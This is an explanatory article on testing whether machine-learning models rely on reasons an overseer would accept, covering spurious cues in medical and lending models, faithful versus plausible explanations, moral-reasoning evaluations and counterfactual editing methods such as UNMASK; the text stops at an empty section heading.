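# Checking that a model's reasons match the reasons a human overseer would endorse

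## What it means to be right for the right reasons

A machine-learning model finds patterns in past examples and uses them to predict answers for new ones. Ordinary training rewards correct answers regardless of how the model reaches them. A model can therefore score well by using the signs an expert would use, or by using something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. Researchers call a model "right for the right reasons" when it reaches correct answers on grounds that people who understand the task would endorse. This matters most to the overseer, the person or body that must decide whether the way a model reaches its outputs is acceptable. The overseer could be a hospital, a regulator or a company about to release a language model.

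### The pneumonia model

In a much-cited case from the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and repeats part of it with newer methods. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Despite the neural networks' higher accuracy, the project team chose not to use them on real patients.

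They did so because of a rule found in a different model. The project was also testing a system that learned explicit if-then rules, which was less accurate but readable, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, but Caruana (2017) recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors the researchers asked thought the rule probably described a true pattern in the data. Asthma patients probably notice breathing trouble early and seek care sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the records showed how patients fared after treatment, while the researchers wanted to decide who should get treatment. Hospitals using a model that rated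 asthma patients as low-risk might have sent them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

The team could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients. But they worried about what else it had learned that nobody had thought to look for. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, in which case the network might have learned to recommend sending them home too.

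Events bore this worry out. For their 2015 paper Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project, 10.86 percent of whom had died. The model builds its prediction as a sum:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, so a person can plot every term. The model had the best AUC of the five methods compared on these data, 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression. Its asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as in the original 1990s project. Its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The original project had missed these two effects, and the researchers suspected them of the same flaw. Because the terms are added together, an expert can set a bad one to zero, or redraw it, and keep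 the rest.

### Two separate questions

A spurious cue is a property that predicts the right answer in the available data but that the overseer would not accept as a reason for it. An accepted feature is one that the overseer would accept as a reason for the output. Asthma can be either, because doctors would accept it as a reason to rate a patient high-risk, but it is a spurious cue when a model uses it to rate a patient low-risk.

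A model does not necessarily use every cue in the data. It relies on a feature if changing that feature alone would change its output. This is easy to check in the additive pneumonia model, where changing asthma from "yes" to "no" and keeping the patient's other 45 features the same raises the predicted risk.

A check of a model's reasons has to establish what the model relies on and whether the overseer would accept it. Experiments on the model can settle what it relies on, but not whether that is acceptable, which depends on what the model is for. In Caruana's example, an insurer that forecasts deaths to set prices and reserves should use the lower death rate of asthma patients, because its forecast concerns people who will get the usual care. A hospital using the same model to decide whom to admit should not rely on that lower rate.

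### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a model by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples they set aside before training. They normally choose those examples at random, so the held-out set resembles the training set, including its spurious cues.

Suppose a hospital holds out 1,000 chest X-rays for testing, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Technicians on the pneumonia ward usually place a small metal marker on the film, while technicians elsewhere rarely do. One model uses the appearance of the lungs and is right about 95 percent of the time, whether or not a marker is present. Another uses only the marker and answers "pneumonia" whenever it detects one.

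| Films | Number | Lung model correct | Marker model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marker | 475 | 451 | 475 |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 25 | 24 | 0 |
| No pneumonia, no marker | 475 | 451 | 475 |
| No pneumonia, marker | 25 | 24 | 0 |
| All films | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

The lung model and the marker model have equal totals. Testing them on ten times as many held-out films would not reveal a difference, because the proportions would stay the same. In a hospital that puts markers on half of its films regardless of diagnosis, the lung model would still be right about 95 percent of the time, while the marker model's accuracy would drop to 50 percent.

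The marker model and the lung model do behave differently on the 50 films where marker and diagnosis disagree. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses such disagreements as a first screen. It takes examples in which a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, and tests whether the model still predicts the cue's usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent. On the 25 healthy patients with a marker, the marker model predicts pneumonia every time and the lung model once. But this test requires someone to suspect the marker first, and it requires some films where marker and diagnosis disagree. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, considered a case with no such disagreements, a set of biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so that sorting by gender gives the same answers as sorting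 by profession.

Real models can fail in the same way as the invented marker model. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use location, whereas most people would have used shape. It therefore did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

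When two rules tie, as in the table, the data doesn't determine which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that this happens in practice. They trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models had equivalent scores on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe how they worked.

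The problem is worse when the two models don't tie. If the lung model were right only 93 percent of the time, the model that relies on the marker would score higher on held-out data. The pneumonia records pose the same problem, since asthma really did predict survival among those patients and a model gains accuracy by using it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious moles. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, in which case the most accurate model on such photographs has to use the ink. That model would be of little help with a mole that no doctor had yet examined.

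Much newer systems have the same weakness. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested openly available models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A language model given only the text of the questions scored 55.3 percent, ahead of two systems that also received the X-ray. It scored 91.8 percent on one block of questions where the finding was always present, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100. To measure reliance on the image directly, the researchers kept each question but swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. One medical model answered "yes" whatever the image. Four systems did use the image, but they changed only about half of their originally correct answers, though all of them should have changed.

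### Faithful and plausible explanations

If scores cannot reveal a model's reasons, a natural next step is to ask for an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse, though an explanation can have either without the other. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output, and plausible if a human finds it convincing.

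The researchers caught the asthma rule because it was faithful but implausible. It correctly stated what the rule-based system did, and it looked wrong to anyone who knew some medicine. If someone had attached a text generator to the neural network that reassuringly explained each low-risk rating by the patient's age and normal temperature, nobody would have had a reason to ask the doctors about it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because it removes the reason to investigate. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning.

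In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how explanations affected 41 law students' trust in a bail model that used race and gender. Only 9.1 percent of those who saw the model itself would have trusted it, compared with 88 percent of those who saw only an explanation that left out race and gender and listed relevant-looking features instead.

This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details of the missing image more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the radiologists by more than 10 percent on average, and its explanations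 were comparable to the reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them. These explanations were plausible but could not have been faithful, because the model had no X-ray to use.

It is less clear how far explanations mislead people in everyday use. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave participants AI answers to hard exam problems, half of them wrong. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised the share of answers participants accepted from 57.3 to 66.0 percent. Most of that rise came from correct answers. The study's figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 54 to about 58 percent, a small change for groups of 25 people. Giving arguments both for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to about 47 percent. The study measured whether people could spot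 wrong answers, not wrong reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give a faithful account of reasoning that led it to a wrong answer.

An overseer cannot establish that explanations are faithful by judging how sensible they sound, or by showing that people make better decisions with them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. They also think that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, since any explanation simplifies, and that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Even that is difficult to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*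 (2026), the available tests are indirect, rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

### Two conditions in one definition

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) calls a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem. A model can meet either of those two conditions on its rules without the other. The paper also proposes a way of training models to meet the standard.

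A model can generalise well for reasons an overseer would not endorse. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that half of their predictive performance disappeared on X-rays from other hospitals. Part of the cause was the style of the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Moving a marker typical of COVID-19 films onto another film raised the predicted odds of disease. Patients' positioning, however, differed between positive and negative films in much the same way in both datasets, and networks could detect a patient's sex in both, which would help wherever the disease was more common in one sex. Some of the remaining performance may therefore have come from cues like these, and a test at a new hospital would not have separated it from performance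 based on signs of disease.

A rule that experts endorse can also fail to generalise, because the signs of disease it relies on may be less common elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues considered whether this explained why their networks did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Many of the positive training X-rays came from scientific publications, which tend to print clear cases, while the other hospitals' labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. Performance still dropped when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so the explanation did not fit their networks, though it could fit others. Expert knowledge also has gaps. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine people may want a model that does better than humans, and such a model may have to use signs that no expert yet recognises.

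Several methods can provide evidence about what a model relies on. An overseer can change one property of an input and see whether the output changes. Feature attributions give each part of an input a score meant to show how much it contributed to the output. Researchers can also look inside the network for features that correspond to a cue and switch them off, which helps when two models give the same outputs on every available test input. Designers can build a model whose predictions are meant to pass through a layer of named human concepts that a person can inspect. Language models can write out a chain of thought before they answer, and an overseer can read it and test whether the answer depends on it.

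## Deciding which reasons count as acceptable

Before anyone can test whether a model relies on accepted features, the overseer has to write down which features those are. Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications. Each application has a form (income, debts, repayment history, name, postcode) and a short letter explaining what the money is for. The lender could write its standard in any of these forms:

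| Form | What the lender might write |
|---|---|
| Mask over the input | Ignore the name and postcode on every application. |
| Highlighted rationale | On this application, the words "my contract ends in May" justify the low score. |
| List of concepts | Use only income, debt, repayment history and stable employment. |
| Required invariance | Changing the name must not change the score. |
| Required sensitivity | Higher debts, with all else equal, must lower the score. |

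A mask is a grid of ones and zeros that marks which parts of the input the model must not use. It doesn't specify how the model should use the other parts. The doctors in the pneumonia project would have gained little by masking asthma, because they wanted it to raise the predicted risk rather than lower it. Masking the postcode also fails if the employer's address reveals the neighbourhood. In letters and photographs, the unwanted part appears in different places, so someone has to mark each example, which makes the training method of Ross and colleagues laborious to apply to large datasets.

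In a highlighted rationale, an expert marks the evidence that justifies one decision. This can capture evidence that no general rule anticipates, but the expert can't highlight an absence, such as a lack of missed payments. The rationale also doesn't specify whether the unmarked words are forbidden or merely unnecessary.

A list of concepts can include some that no single data field records, such as stable employment. Their effect then depends largely on how the lender measures them. If it measures stable employment as years without a gap in work, it will also penalise parental leave.

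An invariance requires that score(t(x)) = score(x) for every application x and every permitted change t. The lender can test this by comparing the scores of paired applications, without looking inside the model or knowing the right decision on any application. However, a model that gives everyone the same score passes the test, and swapping the applicant's name doesn't remove other clues to their religion, such as a letter that mentions their mosque.

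Required sensitivities rule out a model that gives everyone the same score. The lender should define them for the score rather than the final decision, since a very rich applicant may deserve the loan with or without some extra debt. A model can still lower the score for higher debts but give them far too little weight. A lender would probably need to combine several of these forms, because masks and invariances only exclude reasons, and a model also needs reasons it can use.

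### Why the data cannot show that a cue is spurious

Suppose the lender's records show that people who apply after midnight default more often. Perhaps many of them work irregular shifts for unsteady pay, so the hour is a rough proxy for income stability, which the lender has good reason to consider. Or perhaps the lender ran a late-night advertising campaign that year that attracted people already in financial trouble, and the pattern will disappear when the campaign ends. Both explanations fit the records, so someone has to know about the campaign to choose between them.

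Training does not make the distinction either. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With the correct label y written as +1 or −1, the feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

which means that it agrees with the label on average. By that measure, an animal's ears are no better than any other equally predictive pattern in a picture.

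An overseer who knows why a feature predicts the outcome may still not know whether the model should use it. Marital status might predict repayment for sound economic reasons, but the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on that basis. A feature can be unacceptable because it will stop predicting the outcome or because using it is wrong, and an overseer needs different knowledge to recognise each problem.

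### What US lenders must tell the people they refuse

The same Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the lender has to name the factors that actually counted, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with creditworthiness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation has to be faithful but need not be plausible. A lender can therefore use an odd factor and still comply, but it has to know which factors its model used.

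This duty still applies under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule amending Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. The rule changes the provisions on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes, but leaves those on notices of refusal unchanged.

The change on disparate impact does affect which reasons a lender may use. Under that doctrine, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group more than others, as a postcode rule might. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's note to lenders, advises them to keep testing for such effects, because private plaintiffs may still try to sue under the Act itself. A legal change can therefore make a lender's list of accepted features out of date even if its data and model stay the same.

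### Features that predict well but mean nothing to people

A lender can at least write "age of car" in a letter. Some useful features have no name at all. Ilyas and colleagues found them by studying adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people notice nothing, although a classifier now gets them wrong. They call a useful feature robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the worst change allowed:

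E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

where δ ranges over the permitted small changes. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but fails this test.

The researchers tested whether such features carry real information by altering each training picture imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelling it with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. Yet new classifiers trained on these pictures reached good accuracy on unaltered test pictures. They could hardly have learned this from anything a person can see, so the imperceptible patterns must also occur in real pictures of cats.

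One response is to reject non-robust features, which people cannot perceive. An attacker can reverse them at will, and an overseer who cannot recognise a pattern cannot foresee where it will stop working. A lender also could not name such a pattern to an applicant as the reason for a decision. However, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical reply to Ilyas and colleagues, notes that networks trained without these features were less accurate on natural images. It also asks whether people would use the features if they could perceive them. If they would, the objection to the features is about the limits of human eyesight.

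An overseer probably should not treat all non-robust features the same way. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes features entangled with patterns that people recognise from those that are only artefacts of a dataset. An overseer might accept the first kind and would want to reject the second, but both look like noise.

Chess provides the best evidence that people can learn some of what a machine has found. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself to play at a superhuman level without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in its internal activations. They represented each concept as a direction v and required

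v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activation along the line of play AlphaZero chose and z⁻ its activation along an inferior line. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the sign.) They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, a stage that removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games did not account for them consistently better than human games did.

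Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Of the 13 concepts tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players may have partly learned to look for strange moves in general. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty.

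The result supports the view that an unfamiliar feature can be a sound reason that people have not yet learned, but it does not give an overseer a way to test whether a feature is sound. Doctors could easily learn to read the ink around a suspicious mole, as the skin-cancer classifier did, and they would still be wrong to rely on it. In chess, the rules stay fixed and players can find out whether an idea wins games. A lender gets much poorer feedback because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In lending, showing that experts can learn a feature would therefore be a poor substitute for evidence from new places and periods.

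### Moral judgement

On moral questions, an acceptable output is especially weak evidence of acceptable reasons. No later event shows whether advice about a dying relative was right, and language models have learned from so much moral commentary that they may just be repeating it. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues therefore distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

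Their proposed tests vary the details of a case. The UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where one of the co-authors teaches, gives the example that lying to one's spouse is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, but no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A competent model should be sensitive to the party and invariant to the day.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested the narrower skill of picking out the relevant considerations. In the first of two experiments, they gave six language models 12 moral scenarios from published research. The models had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Members of the public did the same, and the researchers chose the best human answer for each scenario. Then 590 judges compared answers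 in pairs.

No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks. Four did significantly better at identifying relevant features, led by GPT-4o with a coefficient of 0.33. The coefficients are log-odds, so GPT-4o's answer would beat the human one on that task about 58 percent of the time.

Published scenarios may have been in the models' training data, and their writers had already removed most of the irrelevant detail. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded language. This time three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21) and DeepSeek V3 (−0.14). Claude's chance of beating the human answer fell from about 53 to 41 percent. Claude and Gemini also did worse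 at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers didn't either, and the 586 judges rated their answers no better than the public's on any task.

The reversal is some evidence that the added detail had an effect, but the two experiments used different scenarios, so the detail may not be the only cause. The judges may also have responded to style.

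A larger study by some of the same researchers avoids both problems. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 cases with and without irrelevant material and measured how similar the two lists of relevant features were. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The irrelevant material often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not their substance. The researchers point out that a model that gave the same generic list every time would also pass. Lazar, who co-authored the study, writes of it in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that moral sensitivity in short texts "basically seems solved", though he allows that the test may be too weak.

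A model that lists the right considerations may not base its decisions on them. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied models' choices rather than the considerations they list. They placed short, emotionally charged but irrelevant stories before moral scenarios. In scenarios with a clearly better option, unpleasant stories lowered one small model's probability of choosing it by more than 30 percent on average. GPT-4.1, the largest model tested, often showed no significant change. Nobody has shown that the newer models' choices follow from the features they so consistently list.

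### When people disagree about the reasons

Two loan officers can agree to refuse an application but disagree about why. *Discerning What Matters* gives some idea of how much people differ over reasons. On the average comparison, 72 percent of its judges sided with the majority in the first experiment and 73 percent in the second. This agreement is weaker than it sounds because, with roughly nine to twelve judges per comparison, coin tosses would put 61 to 64 percent on the majority side. The judges chose between whole answers, and people asked to highlight individual words would have even more ways to differ.

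Experts' lists of reasons are also incomplete. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written the points that a good analysis should cover. Three leading models had scored only 68 to 72 percent for their analyses. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to list points instead, the lists covered 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers had included. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 points that only a model had listed and 2,542 that only the philosophers had.

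The coverage measure may be lenient, since a very small model reached 81 percent, and a longer list of reasons is not necessarily better. But an overseer who accepted only the reasons on an expert's list would probably reject some good ones.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 moral evaluations of models and found that 52 compared the model's judgements with a reference answer, while only 10 checked whether a judgement fell within a reasonable range. They argue that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) extends this objection to tests that compare a model's reasoning with an ethicist's, and proposes using structural conditions instead of a human standard.

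People may find it easier to agree on what should not matter than on what should. Two experts checked 30 of the altered cases for the 1,000-case study and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant. The check was small and used details written to be irrelevant, but it suggests that an overseer facing disagreement could start with the details that should not change the model's answer.

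## Testing reliance by changing the input

Once an overseer has decided that a detail should not matter, the most direct check is to change it and see whether the output changes. In the additive pneumonia model, this meant switching asthma from "yes" to "no". Photographs and text have no single field to change, so someone has to make a second input that differs from the first only in the suspected cue.

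### The procedure

Suppose a hospital suspects that its pneumonia classifier uses the metal marker on some X-rays. It could run a counterfactual test in four steps:

1. Name the cue precisely enough to edit it. "The metal marker" will do, but "something about the ward" will not.
2. Build pairs of films that differ only in the cue, by pasting a marker onto films without one and painting it out of films that have one.
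3. Run both films in each pair through the model, and record how often the answer changes or how far the predicted probability moves.
4. Repeat the test with a control edit, which alters the film about as much but leaves the cue alone, such as pasting on a blank patch of the same size. Only the change beyond the control's is evidence that the model relies on the marker.

It helps to test both adding and removing a feature. A model that is already certain of pneumonia cannot become much more certain when a marker is added, but it may change its answer when the marker is removed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies such paired edits to reward models, which score a language model's responses as a stand-in for human preferences. It adds a suspected trait to a low-scoring response and removes it from a high-scoring one. The language model that makes the edits is told to preserve everything else,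 including errors. The same reward model then scores the results. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that a trait's effect on responses that have it can differ substantially from its effect on responses that lack it.

### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, needed models that they knew to be reliant on a cue. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class, j, and then measured each model's reliance with a spurious score:

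score = P( model(x with cue) = j, given that model(x) ≠ j )

The score is the share of inputs the model places outside class j that it moves to class j when someone adds the cue. If the model places 500 untagged X-rays outside class j and moves 430 of them to j once they carry the tag, the score is 430/500 = 0.86. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any of their cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

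The experiment used these cut-offs to get clear-cut cases, but a hospital should worry about a score of 0.5 too. With 500 films, the margin of error on the example model's score of 0.86 is about ±0.03, so the score is barely distinguishable from the cut-off. The blank-patch control matters more than the cut-offs. If a blank patch moves 20 of the 500 films to class j, the tag probably explains nearly all of the effect, but if it moves 400, the model may be reacting to any foreign object.

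Computing the score doesn't require knowing the correct answers, only assuming that adding the tag doesn't change them. That assumption is safe for a tag on a hand X-ray. The score doesn't reflect shifts in the model's probabilities that are too small to change the predicted class, so later methods often measure the probabilities instead.

### Contrast sets and revised texts

Earlier work on language often edited the accepted feature instead and left the cues in place. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) had experts make small changes to test examples that usually changed the correct answer. For instance, "Two dogs are face to face" might become "Three dogs are face to face", with the same photographs. A model that relies on incidental wording will tend to repeat its old answer. The paper also measured consistency, the share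 of sets in which the model gets the original and every altered version right.

| Task | Original test | Altered examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Statements about pairs of images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Reading comprehension with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching a phrase to the right word | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

In the last task, a parser had to work out that "with" belongs to "talks" in "demanded talks with local US commanders" but to "demanded" in "demanded talks with great urgency". It rarely changed its choice to suit the phrase. For reviews, people scored 94.3 percent on the originals and 93.9 percent on the altered versions, so the altered reviews were not simply harder. But on one reading task, people's scores also fell, from 95.2 to 88.4.

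Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had paid crowd workers to do something similar on a larger scale, rewriting film reviews to flip the sentiment without making unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3 percent on originals but 55.7 percent on rewritten ones. Training it on both kinds raised its scores to 81.7 percent on originals and 92.0 percent on rewritten reviews. Words for a film's genre had helped predict sentiment in the original reviews, but stopped doing so once each review was paired with a rewritten version that had the opposite label.

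The edits cover only the features that editors change. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a sentence about two children eating, which an editor makes false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on such pairs may learn to check only the verb and miss a change from "two" to "three". Joshi and He trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs in which editors had only inserted words. These models scored 55.0 percent on examples that differed by a negation, while models trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69.3 percent. A test set with one kind of edit has the same limitation, since a model can pass it while ignoring everything the editors left unchanged.

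Language models have since made the editing much less work. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used a language model to write 3,000 altered examples, and people checked a tenth of them.

### Proposing cues, then testing them

All these methods need someone to choose what to edit. *UNMASK* automates that choice for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. This reduced 625 proposed patterns to 10 on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

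The next stage is the screen described earlier, on real examples where the cue and the correct label disagree. Suppose the cue is a negation word, which usually accompanies "contradiction". Among 100 pairs that contain one but are not contradictions, the model wrongly answers "contradiction" 40 times. In a comparison group of 200 pairs without a negation word, it gives that answer 20 times. The two rates are 0.40 and 0.10, and the pooled rate is 60/300 = 0.20, so

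z = (0.40 − 0.10) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × (1/100 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.30 / 0.049 ≈ 6.1

A value above about 2.3 passes at the 1 percent level that UNMASK uses, so this cue passes easily. But sentences with negation words may differ from the others in length or topic, and the model could be responding to those differences instead.

UNMASK therefore edits the text only after this screen. One language model rewrites each example to remove the cue while keeping the correct label, and the cue's code confirms the removal. A second language model then labels the new text without being given the correct label, and UNMASK discards the edit if the two labels differ. UNMASK concludes that the classifier uses a cue if removing it lowers the probability of the cue's usual label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

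The screen removed none of the 10 cues for either of the two classifiers tested, BERT and RoBERTa, both older language models. The edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Four of the ten illustrate the range:

| Cue | Usual label | Edited pairs | Average drop (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
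| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 78 | 6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

The last cue had the strongest association with its label in the data, and UNMASK presents it as proof that a strong association does not guarantee reliance. The principle is right, but this cue is a poor example. The average drop was larger than for a cue that passed, and with only 27 pairs the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. It is safer to say nobody knows whether BERT uses this cue.

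The confirmed cues also call for some caution. A human reviewer judged that 45 of 50 edited sentence pairs had kept their correct label and that the other five had drifted towards "neither". A model that ignored the cue and read those five correctly would also lower its probability for the old label. If one pair in ten drifted like this, the average probability could fall by as much as 10 points, more than several of the measured drops. The method compares each edit only with the original text, with no control rewrite to reveal such drift. Drift probably doesn't explain BERT's reaction to the third cue in the table, because RoBERTa hardly reacted to the same edits.

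The edits did not confirm that BERT relied on any of the screened cues in film reviews. These cues were words such as "terrible" and "superb", and removing them changed the average probability by less than one point. Each rewritten review had to keep its sentiment, so a bad review without "terrible" was still negative, and BERT still classified it that way.

On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, removing any of the ten cues lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. Seven of the cues concerned race, religion, sexual orientation or related social issues, and most overseers would reject them as reasons to call a comment toxic. The largest drop, however, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which many people would accept as a reason.

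### Worst-group accuracy

A counterfactual test measures how much an output changes, but not how many mistakes result. To measure the mistakes, an overseer can divide ordinary test data into groups by cue and correct answer, then report the model's accuracy on its worst group. In the earlier X-ray example, the two models had the same overall accuracy, but worst-group accuracy was about 95 percent for the lung model and zero for the marker model.

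BERT averaged 92.6 percent accuracy on CivilComments but 59.0 percent on the worst of 16 groups, each defined by a label and an identity mentioned in the comment. RoBERTa had relied on fewer of the sentence-pair cues, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was slightly lower, at 55.7 percent. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about a model's reasons on another.

Results on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share many words, confirm the finding about shared words. When the second sentence followed from the first, BERT was right more than 97 percent of the time. When it did not, BERT was right only 1 to 10 percent of the time, depending on the type of sentence, and RoBERTa was right 30 to 81 percent of the time.

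The measure requires a label for the cue on every example, which can be expensive. UNMASK gets these labels by running each cue's code over the data. Using them to retrain BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 71.8 percent, close to the 70.1 percent that earlier work reached with hand-made labels.

### Image models that an overseer can only query

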